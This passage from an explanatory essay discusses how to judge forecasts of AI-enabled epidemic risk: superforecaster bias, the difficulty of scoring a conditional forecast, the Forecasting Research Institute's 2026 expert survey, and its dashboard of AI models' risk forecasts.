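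The superforecasters may also simply tend to expect little change. That would explain why they did best on the trial, where the result was disappointing, but underestimated AI more than the experts did, both in the 2022 tournament and in Todd's comparison. If so, they are the wrong people to rely on for whether the capable pool is about to grow quickly, even though their record elsewhere is good. Across all 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025, they did about as well as experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

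### Checking a conditional forecast

Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true. The virology condition did come true, so 2028 will in principle test the 1.5% figure, but the test will be almost useless. A year without an epidemic has a 98.5% chance if the risk is 1.5% and a 99.7% chance if it is 0.3%, so it would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.01. It would take nearly 250 such years, with the risk unchanged throughout, to favour the lower figure by twenty to one.

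An epidemic would be more informative. If people could agree on its cause, it would favour the higher figure by five to one. Even then, it wouldn't show that AI had raised the risk fivefold, because that would require knowing how often epidemics would have happened without the AI, and 2028 can't be observed a second time without it.

Researchers can still check parts of the reasoning. They can check whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, as in the calculation with $q$ and $r$. They can also ask people in advance how a result would change their forecasts, then see whether the forecasts change that way. The survey on the trial was partly designed for this second check. If a repeat of the trial finds that 25% of novices succeed with AI, the institute can ask the same forecasters whether they now say 0.7%. If they do, they predicted their own response correctly, though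 0.7% could still be badly wrong.

The trial shows the value of forecasting results that will be known soon. Writing for METR (2026), Righetti calls the advance predictions a very useful reference point for interpreting the trial's result. Without them, people on either side could have claimed afterwards that they had expected it.

### Forecasts from later in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent relevant survey of people, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered AI risks in general. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. This fivefold difference is hard to compare with the earlier fivefold rise because the event is at least several thousand times larger and need not involve biology. The rapid scenario also includes AI that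 can match the best people at physical tasks, which would remove the need for a novice to do any physical work.

In September, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of AI models' forecasts for several dangers, including human-caused epidemics. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how the dashboard takes the median of four leading models' answers. The models also predict the top score on an index of AI ability six months ahead, then estimate how the risks would change if the score turned out higher or lower. In September, assuming a score at the 75th percentile of their predictions raised their forecast of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42.

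This improves on the earlier surveys in one respect, because after six months it is known which condition came true. The models update their forecasts weekly, so researchers could also check whether their risk estimates then change as predicted, though they would have to allow for newer models replacing old ones. The best models now forecast about as well as superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, but that benchmark uses questions whose outcomes can be checked, and no one has a set of past AI-enabled epidemics to score the models on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, describes checking such estimates against real outcomes as an unsolved problem and adds that human expert groups disagree too much to provide a firm baseline.

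The models' answers are not fully independent of the human ones either. Each model searches the web before it answers, so it can find the 0.3% and 1.5% figures from the institute's earlier surveys. If the dashboard's results end up near those figures, that may be because the models found them.
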